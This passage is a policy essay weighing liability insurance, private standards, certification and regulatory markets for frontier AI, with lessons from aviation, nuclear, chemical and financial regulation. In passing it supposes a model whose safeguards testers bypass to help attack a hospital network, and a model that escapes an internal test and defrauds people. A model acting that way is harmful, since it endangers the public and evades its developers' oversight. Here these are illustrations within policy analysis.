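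The cap is a larger problem because it frees operators by law from paying for any harm above it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, roughly twelve times the most that the American industry would have to pay. Congress accepted the cap because it wanted nuclear power to exist. AI developers are already building their products without a cap, so the public has less reason to offer them one.

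### What insurers cover now

Ordinary business insurance probably covers many of the small harms AI causes today. Trout describes professional liability policies that might pay if an AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code, and general liability policies that might pay if AI in a physical product injures someone. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the problems seen by late 2025, including false answers and copyright claims. But very few policies mentioned AI explicitly, so an insurer could dispute a claim.

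More insurers have begun to exclude AI from this cover, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared new exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers offer policies that explicitly cover AI. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured because policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for a single claim.

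Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance on their own. A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay, and founders who underestimate a danger are less likely to insure against it. Rival developers would benefit from funding safety together, but each would prefer the others to pay.

Insurers are also reluctant, because they have almost no past losses or court decisions to base a price on and the technology changes constantly. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10% of that amount a year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5%. Insurers would probably not offer cover above about $500 million.

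### A compulsory mutual

Trout therefore recommends a law that would require the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failure. Developers also could not use a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, because it would do little to restrain its owner.

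Since no ordinary insurer would offer such a policy, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurers cover them jointly at a higher price. Trout prefers the mutual because developers could lend it their engineers, share the cost of safety research and get back any surplus. The mutual could also refuse to cover a careless member.

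A law that made many companies insure against all kinds of AI harm for smaller sums would do much less. Insurers would compete on price, wait to learn about the risk from losses, and exclude catastrophes if they could. The biggest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

The judgment-proof example shows how much the better design depends on the insurer's own efforts. If an insurer could cover the full $100 billion and see whether the developer took the precaution, taking it would cut a fair annual premium from $1 billion to $500 million, and the developer would spend the $300 million it requires. But with only its own $20 billion at risk, the developer saves $100 million by taking the precaution. A $2 billion policy raises that saving to $110 million, and $20 billion of insurance, about the commercial limit, raises it to $200 million. In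 both cases the developer would still decline the precaution unless the insurer made it a condition of cover.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge which precautions matter, because insurers have assessed individual companies' cybersecurity so poorly. Trout replies that government agencies would face the same difficulty, and that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage it from releasing models too quickly or too widely. This is a fair argument for charging some premium, but a crude one gives developers no reason to choose the safer of two designs. To reward the safer design, an insurer would need the expertise to identify it, and most of the experts work for the companies being insured.

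A compulsory mutual would also be hard to call light-touch regulation. If a developer may not operate without cover and only one insurer offers it, that insurer can stop a release as effectively as a licensing office. Unlike an official, the insurer would have its own money at stake, but its members would be competitors with an interest in keeping newcomers out, so Stigler's warning about capture applies to it as much as to a government agency.

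Trout suggests that the government could insure losses beyond what private insurers can cover and charge developers according to their risk. Insurance against a danger such as human extinction would never pay anyone, so the premium would be a tax like Pigou's, and officials would have to estimate the harm in advance. Officials have a poor record of pricing risk. The federal flood insurance programme has struggled to charge enough, and the terrorism programme charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack.

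## Private standards, auditors and licensed private regulators

Defenders of light-touch regulation would let private bodies write and run safety tests for AI models. Insurers need such tests to charge less for safer models, and courts need a benchmark for deciding whether a developer was careful.

Supporters of private governance mainly cite expertise. Private salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000, according to Mueller and Yoo (2025) in *Taking Standards Seriously*, and few government agencies could match that. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. They might ask it to make AI less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review the AI's work. But Ball concedes that the British and American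 governments staffed their AI safety institutes well, which weakens the argument from expertise. The same professions could also lobby whoever supervises the private bodies.

The role of private bodies can vary widely, as three designs show. Mueller and Yoo favour *voluntary consensus standards*. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing whether a model resists misuse. Companies, academics and civil-society groups write these standards together, and each company decides whether to adopt them.

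Ball proposes *opt-in certification*. A government commission would license private regulators, and developers that met a regulator's standards would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government set the outcome it wants and license competing private regulators. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be among the buyers.

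| | Voluntary standards | Opt-in certification | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Standards organisations | Private regulators | Government sets the outcome, and private regulators choose the methods |
| Who checks it | The developer or an auditor it hires | A private regulator, every year | A private regulator, under government audit |
| Who can punish a developer | Courts, consumer-protection agencies and customers | The private regulator, by withdrawing legal protection | The private regulator, with fines or orders |
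| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes |

### One developer under each design

Suppose a developer called Alder is about to release a model that writes excellent code. In a safety check, testers get past its safeguards, and the model helps them break into a copy of a hospital's network.

Under voluntary standards, Alder does not have to apply to anyone for approval. It may send engineers to help write the standard, or read the published version and test its own model. After the failed check, it can repair the safeguards, look for a looser standard, or release the model as it is, and nobody could stop the release. If Alder falsely advertised that it met the standard, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue it for deception. If a criminal then used the model against a real hospital, the hospital could argue that a careful developer would have followed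 the standard. Mueller and Yoo expect courts to accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof.

Under opt-in certification, Alder applies to a licensed regulator. Ball wants the regulator to examine the whole company, including its security and research practices, because developers change their models almost weekly. If Alder passes, it gets a certificate and a yearly audit. While Alder keeps the certificate, a hospital cannot sue it in tort over a customer's attack unless Alder was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Alder remains liable for what it does with its own models, for example if one escapes from an internal test and starts defrauding people. After the failed check, the regulator can withdraw the certificate. Alder may still release the model, but any hospital that suffers an attack can then sue Alder under ordinary law.

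In a regulatory market, Alder must sign a contract with a licensed regulator by a date the government sets. The government might require that AI models not make unskilled criminals much better at attacking hospitals, and leave the regulator to work out how to test for that. After the failed check, the regulator can order Alder to repair the safeguards and fine it if it refuses, provided the government has granted those powers. If the order also forbids release until the repair works, the system amounts to licensing with a private examiner. Alder can switch regulators, but each must achieve the same outcome.

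The hospitals give up the most under opt-in certification, because they lose a legal claim in return for more careful developers. Suppose that without certification, attacks using Alder's model would cost the hospitals $50 million a year, and they could recover half of that in court. Certification would leave them better off only if it prevented more than half of the damage.

Ball defends the exchange by noting that a phone company doesn't pay when a caller defrauds someone, and that only about half of the compensation in American tort cases reaches the victims. The second point is a good reason to look for something cheaper than lawsuits. The phone company comparison is weaker, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with an attack, while a phone company can hardly tell a fraudster's call from any other. Ball would also accept letting protection shrink or end above a certain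 loss, such as $500 million of property damage. That would keep developers liable for the worst harms, though those are also the harms they are least able to pay for.

### When the developer chooses its examiner

An auditor whose clients can leave has a reason to go easy on them. If one auditor would pass Alder's model and another would fail it, Alder will prefer the first, and other auditors may lower their demands to compete. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight.

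Ball's remedy is to make it risky for companies to choose a lenient regulator. Suppose Alder and a rival both choose the most lenient one, and the rival's poorly supervised model then causes a disaster. The government commission can revoke the regulator's licence, which would strip Alder of its legal protection too. Alder therefore has a reason to avoid regulators known to be lenient.

The threat of losing its licence works better on a regulator with more clients. Suppose a regulator has four clients, each worth $50 million in future profits, and one will leave if it fails an audit. If the regulator is strict, it loses $50 million. If it is lenient, it keeps the client but risks its licence and all $200 million. Leniency is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%. With *n* equally valuable clients, the chance must be above 1/*n*, so a regulator with two clients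 will be strict only if it thinks it would otherwise probably lose its licence. A regulator with one client would lose as much by being strict as by losing its licence.

This is a serious problem at the frontier, where regulators would have only a handful of developers to divide among themselves. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. They suggest capping each regulator's market share to preserve competition, but a cap would also leave each regulator with fewer clients and so less to lose. A regulator with many clients would have more to lose, but the commission might hesitate to revoke its license because half the industry could lose its protection at once. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct.

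Ball also suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off regulators' boards, and limiting how many staff come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but regulators would still depend on their clients' fees.

In a regulatory market, the main protection is supposed to be the outcome target. Private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but one that missed the target would lose its licence even if its clients were happy. Rivals would have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but they would still need money and expertise. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was inadequate.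 Hadfield and Clark use this case to argue that delegating checks without paying for supervision is dangerous.

Voluntary standards can be lenient before any audit takes place, because companies may choose whichever standards organisation writes the weakest rules. Mueller and Yoo reply that a company that abandoned a stricter standard with broad public support would damage its reputation and invite government regulation. They add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things, so no single group can easily control a standard. They propose safeguards such as requiring agreement within each group of participants, so that companies cannot simply outvote civil society.

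The reply relies heavily on the threat of regulation. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that self-regulation can weaken that threat, because the industry then appears to lawmakers to be dealing with the problem. Freedman runs Fathom, a policy organisation that campaigns for licensed verifiers. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal, so both have an interest in the alternative. But the objection is sound, because a government that has promised not to regulate cannot also use the threat of regulation to push companies into strict standards.

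None of the three designs has the government choose the auditor, although this would most directly reduce the auditor's incentive to pass its client's model. Developers could pay into a common fund, and officials could randomly assign each developer a licensed auditor for several years. Alder could not dismiss an auditor for failing its model, so the auditor would gain little by passing it. But Alder also could not leave a slow or incompetent auditor, and an auditor with better methods would win no extra clients. Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, wants competition because it rewards better methods. Losing that reward seems to matter little for a common, well-understood check, but it matters more where nobody yet knows how to do the check well, as with the most dangerous abilities of AI models.

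A milder remedy is to publish evaluators' reviews. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill. An independent evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. Other experts could then spot a suspiciously generous review, although an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

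### Outcomes that nobody can measure yet

Outcome targets are easy to state for self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents, and some are easy to state for chatbots too. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. An auditor can check both figures quickly, but they are a much poorer measure of how well the model resists a determined criminal who keeps rewording a question.

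Biological weapons are harder still. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the government licenses companies to test whether people can misuse frontier models to make such weapons. The target is "high confidence" that a model would not make terrorists or other private groups better at producing dangerous toxins, even if they used the most advanced methods of getting past its safeguards. This target is not numerical. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and would refine the requirement as it learned from the first licence applicants.

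Statistical tests provide only limited evidence that a safeguard will hold. If testers made 3,000 random attempts to get past it and all of them failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random. They share whatever works, and a method discovered after the test could succeed nearly every time. Officials also cannot wait and count successful attacks, as they count car accidents, because a single one could be catastrophic.

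Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators won't compete by lowering quality holds only if the government can tell good results from bad. Where the government relies on expert judgment, the protection against lenient regulators is weaker, because a regulator may do better by persuading the experts that a cheap test is good enough. Regulatory markets should therefore work best for frequent, visible harms such as fraud and biased hiring. They offer less assurance about the harms that worry advocates of licensing.

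Mueller and Yoo see the difficulty of measuring AI risks as a reason to prefer standards, which can specify what companies should do without setting a target for the result. For example, a standard might require 500 hours of attempted attacks by specialists, and an auditor could confirm that they had done the work. But if nobody can measure the remaining risk, the standard's writers don't know whether 500 hours is enough. By 2025 the main international AI standards committee had issued dozens of standards, mostly on management, concepts and terminology.

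Under opt-in certification, private regulators would write their own standards and would at first have no outcome targets to meet. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge them by results, such as the number of injuries involving their clients' models. After a few years, the government commission could compare regulators fairly on common harms, but it might not be able to tell a good regulator of catastrophic risks from a bad one until a catastrophe happened.

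### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how much risk to accept. Hadfield and Freedman distinguish a technical gap, in which governments know too little about AI, from a democratic gap, in which unelected companies make choices for everyone. They argue that markets can close the technical gap, since private bodies can hire experts and develop better tests, but that only governments can close the democratic gap.

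Statisticians can measure how often a hiring model rejects men and women, but bias can be measured in several ways, and choosing one means deciding what counts as fair. American courts decide such questions under discrimination law, and voters can change the law. Hadfield and Clark object that an international standards document on AI bias treats these questions as technical matters for engineers.

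By this test, voluntary standards do worst. Mueller and Yoo would include civil-society groups in the process and support them, but they admit that taking part takes time and money that large companies can spare more easily. Opt-in certification does only slightly better. Ball wants the commission to mainly judge private regulators' technical competence and would not give the commission broad rulemaking power, so private regulators would still decide what level of safety is sufficient.

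Regulatory markets let the government decide how much risk is acceptable, at least when it can state a clear target. If the target is only "high confidence", the expert group decides in practice. Elected officials could keep more control by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and leaving the experts to judge whether a model meets it.

### Why a developer would opt in

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht broadly supports private AI governance but doubts several parts of Ball's plan. He objects that developers would seek certification only while they feared liability. If certification cost Alder $30 million a year and saved it $50 million in expected claims, Alder would join, but not if more predictable courts reduced its expected claims to $20 million. Supporters of the plan would therefore have a reason to oppose sensible tort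 reforms.

Ball answered in a comment that he "rejects the casino", meaning the apparently random way in which courts impose liability. Leicht replied that the plan needs courts to keep working this way, because the fear of returning to them keeps developers certified. Leicht seems right on this point. The general shield from liability for misuse that Neil Chilson requested from Congress would be even worse for the plan, since it would give uncertified developers the protection that Ball wants them to earn through certification.

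Other incentives could partly replace the fear of lawsuits. Ball expects a certificate to help developers win customers in regulated industries, and thinks this could matter more to them than a government fine. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers could offer certified developers lower premiums, and that governments could refuse to buy from uncertified ones. These incentives are likely to influence a company that sells to banks more than one that expects its next model to transform the economy.

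Leicht worries more about the second kind of developer. Leicht's longer article in The Dispatch, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, argues that the prospect of a lawsuit years later will not deter people who believe they are about to change the world. They could ignore certification and release the model, and no private regulator could stop them. Compulsory participation would not solve this unless the regulator could also block a release.

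Leicht also fears that governments would stop learning about AI if private bodies did the everyday work. Officials would still have to study ordinary models, much as the private regulators do, to recognise the rare one that called for direct intervention. The country would have to pay for similar expertise twice, and lawmakers might decline to. Ball's paper contains a partial answer, which is that Congress may not fund public expertise even without private regulators. The agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties but still lacks money and modern computers. This is a good argument against relying entirely on a public agency. But a commission that cannot judge the private regulators cannot credibly threaten to revoke their licences, so Ball's plan needs public expertise too.

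National security may be the hardest problem for the plan. A government could exempt militarily useful models from private oversight to speed up their development or protect secrets, and favoured developers would then escape the rules that bound their rivals. Or it could demand such costly security measures from private regulators that few new ones could afford to enter the market. Ball expects developers to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that might punish them, but Leicht thinks secrets are easier to withhold from a private body than from the government. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support Leicht, because the government acted directly once it considered the models a security matter. Ball's plan could survive in a reduced form, with private regulators handling the more ordinary dangers, because his list of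 safeguards for frontier AI already includes government testing of models for national-security risks before release.

In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage liked much about Ball's idea, partly because it seemed politically achievable. The two exchanged written comments without reaching a conclusion, and Brundage was not sure he still agreed with all of his own comments.

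### What became of the bills

California came close to trying opt-in certification. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified their AI. By May, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise. This made certification less valuable. Alder would not pay $30 million for certification if the presumption saved it only half of its $50 million in expected claims. Ball accepts that some developers would probably decline such an offer.

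The California Senate's appropriations committee held back SB 813 in 2025. The January 2026 version centred on a state commission and "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Lawmakers later dropped the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 on 30 August.

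SB 813 became law on 9 September. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must act by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also consult working groups and report to the legislature. The summary mentions no protection from liability and no duty on developers to hire a verifier. California has thus kept the licensed verifiers from Ball's plan but removed the liability protection that gave developers a reason to use them.

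Ohio's House Bill 628 is closer to the original idea. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the state's Attorney General would license verifiers and could revoke their licences, and developers of verified AI would get a rebuttable presumption against liability for injuries and property damage. Participation would be voluntary for both verifiers and developers. The commission expects the presumption to affect very few cases at first. A House committee held hearings on the bill in March 2026.

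Other states have been more cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 directing a state commission to study a system of independent verifiers (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme the following month. If developers volunteer, the pilot could provide early evidence on how strict verifiers are when developers don't have to hire them. It would provide more evidence if the state published how many models each verifier failed and whether developers then switched verifiers.

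## What earlier industries show

It will take years to learn how strict private regulators of AI would be, but older American industries have already tried most of what defenders of markets propose. Internet companies grew under very few new rules. Airlines began setting their own fares while a government agency continued to regulate safety. Nuclear operators and chemical makers policed themselves, and Congress kept regulators out of the private trade in derivatives.

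### Internet commerce

In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the Clinton White House said the private sector should lead the growth of online business. It wanted governments to let companies regulate themselves where they could and to avoid rules tied to particular technologies, because such rules would probably be out of date before they took effect. Contract and fraud law still applied, so the policy was close to what defenders of markets now want for AI.

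In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. That gave companies a reason not to moderate. The next year, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, whether or not it moderates. The law also protects companies that leave harmful posts up. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that it protected AOL, even though a man had complained to the company about fake advertisements on its service that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed his phone number.

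The White House expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The Census Bureau counted about $28 billion of online retail sales in 2000 and $1.2 trillion in 2024. Section 230 probably helped, since few companies could have hosted millions of posts while being legally liable for each one. But light regulation cannot explain all of the growth, because online shopping also boomed in China, where the government controlled the internet tightly.

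Self-regulation did worse on privacy. The White House had promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies failed to protect personal data. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that over 85% collected personal information, but only 14% told visitors anything about how they used it. Two years later, the FTC (2000) found that only 20% of the busiest commercial sites followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and asked Congress for a law. Swindle (2000), one of two dissenting commissioners, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, the Commerce Secretary also questioned the need for new laws. Twenty-five years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on online privacy, so companies that ignored the warning had lost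 little.

Other harms are harder to measure. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by roughly a fifth as much as losing a job does. Although this is good evidence of harm, it is only weak evidence against Section 230, because the students seem to have suffered mainly from comparing themselves with others, which no one could have sued over even without Section 230.

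AI resembles the early internet in how fast the technology changes and how many people use it. However, AOL could argue that it was passing on other people's words, and an AI developer has a much weaker case for this because a chatbot writes its own answers. AI might also help someone make a pathogen, which an online shop in 1997 could not have done. The internet case therefore supports leaving ordinary uses of AI to general law well, but it offers little evidence about catastrophic harm.

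### Airlines

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines choose their own routes and fares. The Federal Aviation Administration still had to approve aircraft designs, license pilots and oversee maintenance. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would spend less on safety.

Alfred Kahn, the economist who had led the Civil Aeronautics Board and campaigned for airline deregulation, reported that airline accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45% below their average in the years before, depending on the measure. Kahn was hardly neutral, and flying had been getting safer for decades. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which also examined other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, reported 14 to 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991. Airlines were operating at least ten times as many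 flights by then, so the risk per flight had fallen by more than 95%. Price competition evidently did not stop this improvement, but much of it came before deregulation in 1978, so there is little reason to credit competition for it.

Airlines and aircraft makers have strong reasons to care about safety, because a crash is impossible to hide and frightens passengers away from the whole industry. Government investigators publish the cause of each major crash, so every company can learn from it.

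The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve technical data on its behalf. The commission praised this in 2011 as a good way to share experts. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

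Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX while the company was hurrying to match a new Airbus model. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, 39% of the employees in this role who answered an internal survey had perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency made the serious mistake of letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

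The Boeing case supports Hadfield and Clark's call for well-funded supervision, but it also gives opponents of licensing an argument, since the FAA had every power a licensing office would need and still failed. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, which shows that a market can heavily punish a company it failed to deter.

The airline case supports combining competition with advance approval of AI models, which is stricter than light-touch regulation. But the case may overstate how well advance approval would work for AI. Unlike AI models, aircraft designs change slowly and stay in use for decades. Investigators can also usually recover the flight recorders after a crash, whereas an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may leave no comparable evidence.

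### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why. Its title comes from a chief executive quoted in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012): "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead, so the public could close every reactor after another accident and still have electricity.

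Shared danger alone does not make companies careful. Suppose 45 operators each expect $1 billion in future profits, and a $5 million precaution at one plant would cut the chance of an accident that closes the industry by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $45 million to the operators together but only $1 million to the plant's owner, so the owner would skip it. The other 44 have a reason to make the owner take it, but they need a way to do so.

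The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, sends teams to assess each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management, and then brief the chief executive in person. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president showed all the chief executives how their plants ranked, from the best group to the worst. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, but it softened the language to avoid upsetting the executives. Its criticism became more candid when it began sending each report only to the plant's owner.

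The system faced a hard test at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found managers there unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive did not help. INPO then formed a panel from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted.

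INPO also had outside support. James Ellis, one of its chief executives, listed insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account, so a bad grade can be expensive as well as embarrassing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety agency, could also close a plant. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Safety improved in the following decades. Unplanned outages became rarer, especially at the plants that had performed worst before the accident. The average reactor produced less than half of its possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. It is uncertain how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also changed its oversight after 1979, and larger and more experienced companies later took over many plants. Researchers also have no good comparison group, since nearly every operator joined INPO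 at once.

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned market prices for their power, and this competition does not appear to have harmed safety. Hausman (2014) found that the sold reactors had, if anything, a better safety record than the rest. At the prices and costs Taylor and Wolak give, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned about $1 million a day above its running costs, so its owner had good reason to prevent faults that would shut it down. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller and less certain improvement.

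Hausman adds that the result probably depended on a regulator that could close unsafe plants, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. High prices can also reverse the incentive. In Texas in 2011, electricity briefly sold for $3,000 a megawatt-hour. At that price, a reactor earns as much in an hour as in three ordinary days, which could tempt its owner to keep it running when it should be shut down.

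Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the NRC let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. In March 2002 workers discovered that a leak had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. INPO wrote a confidential report on the failure, which Ideastream Public Media (2002) covered only after somebody leaked it. Confidentiality made INPO franker with operators, but it kept the public from judging how well INPO worked.

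Frontier AI has few developers, as nuclear power had few operators, but nuclear operators mostly sold electricity at regulated prices in their own regions, so they lost little by teaching each other. An AI developer that showed its rivals how it trains its models could lose its lead. Nuclear operators also cooperated because they feared that one accident would close the whole industry. That threat is weaker for AI, since a government that sees AI as essential to its economy and army is unlikely to respond to one accident by closing the industry.

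### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A member had to work on reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

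In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but too few had joined or left after 1990 for this to be a strong test. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly 50%, so it could have accurately reported progress even if the programme had achieved nothing.

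Later research supports the main finding. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, accounts more carefully for companies choosing whether to join, and finds no reduction in pollution at members' plants. In some of its estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9% for a plant of a given size, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal improvement.

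The same researchers reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. This estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution leads companies to join but does not itself affect accidents. That assumption is doubtful, because a company under pressure may improve its management generally. When the researchers instead compared members with similar non-members, they found that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

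The contrast probably arises because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice from other members mainly helps a company do what is already profitable. If AI follows this pattern, developers that share safety methods will become better at preventing leaks of their own secrets than at preventing attacks on hospitals.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme protected its image. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how chemical companies' share prices responded when a rival had an accident. The companies lost about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it, but the loss was negligible once the programme existed. Barnett and King suggest that members achieved this by communicating better with the public, whatever their actual performance. Companies have a reason to police each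 other because they fear sharing the blame for an accident, so a programme that calms the public too well can remove the pressure that led them to create it.

The association did not require third-party certification until 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that it had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors may have been lenient, or they may have found problems that nobody punished. An AI audit that checks only whether a developer has the right policies could also have little effect.

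### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Traders buy some derivatives on public exchanges and arrange others privately, or "over the counter". In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the US agency that regulates commodity trading, asked whether the private contracts needed more regulation. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected that the buyers and sellers were large institutions that could protect themselves. Congress agreed and passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which exempted most of these contracts from federal regulation and from state gambling laws.

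The most dangerous contracts were credit default swaps, in which a seller collects regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's losses if a borrower fails to pay. They work like insurance, but the seller did not have to set money aside as an insurer must. The insurance group AIG sold this protection on about $79 billion of complicated mortgage investments, expecting never to pay out. Buyers did not know how many other such contracts AIG had signed. When house prices fell, AIG could not meet its buyers' demands for cash, and in September 2008 the government began a rescue that reached about $180 billion.

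The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded in 2011 that derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and that the 2000 law was "a key turning point". The face value of private derivatives had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion between the law's passage and June 2008. Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Three noted that housing bubbles and bank failures had also occurred in European countries with different rules, and the fourth mainly blamed American housing policy.

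The dissenters have a good case that the law was not the only cause of the crisis. Taylor and Wolak add that heavily regulated firms also took extreme risks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Congress had created, had their own regulator, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not object when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006. But AIG's failure closely fits the case for regulation, because the company profited immediately from taking on a rare risk, outsiders could not see how large the risk was, and the public paid for the failure.

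Taylor and Wolak think financial firms lacked the incentive that Rees found in nuclear power. The economy cannot do without banks, so one bank's failure does not threaten to close the others. AI developers could end up in a similar position if enough businesses and government agencies depend on them. But the losses could differ in kind, because the government could replace AIG's money but could not undo an engineered pandemic.

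### The conditions that mattered

Companies govern themselves best when five conditions hold. One company's failure should hurt the others, failures should be visible, and the companies should be few enough to watch each other. The state should be ready to step in, and early losses should be small enough to learn from. This is how well the five industries met the conditions, with frontier AI for comparison:

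| | Shared reputation | Visible failures | Few members | Credible state threat | Losses small enough to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet commerce | Weak | Some | No | Weak | Mostly |
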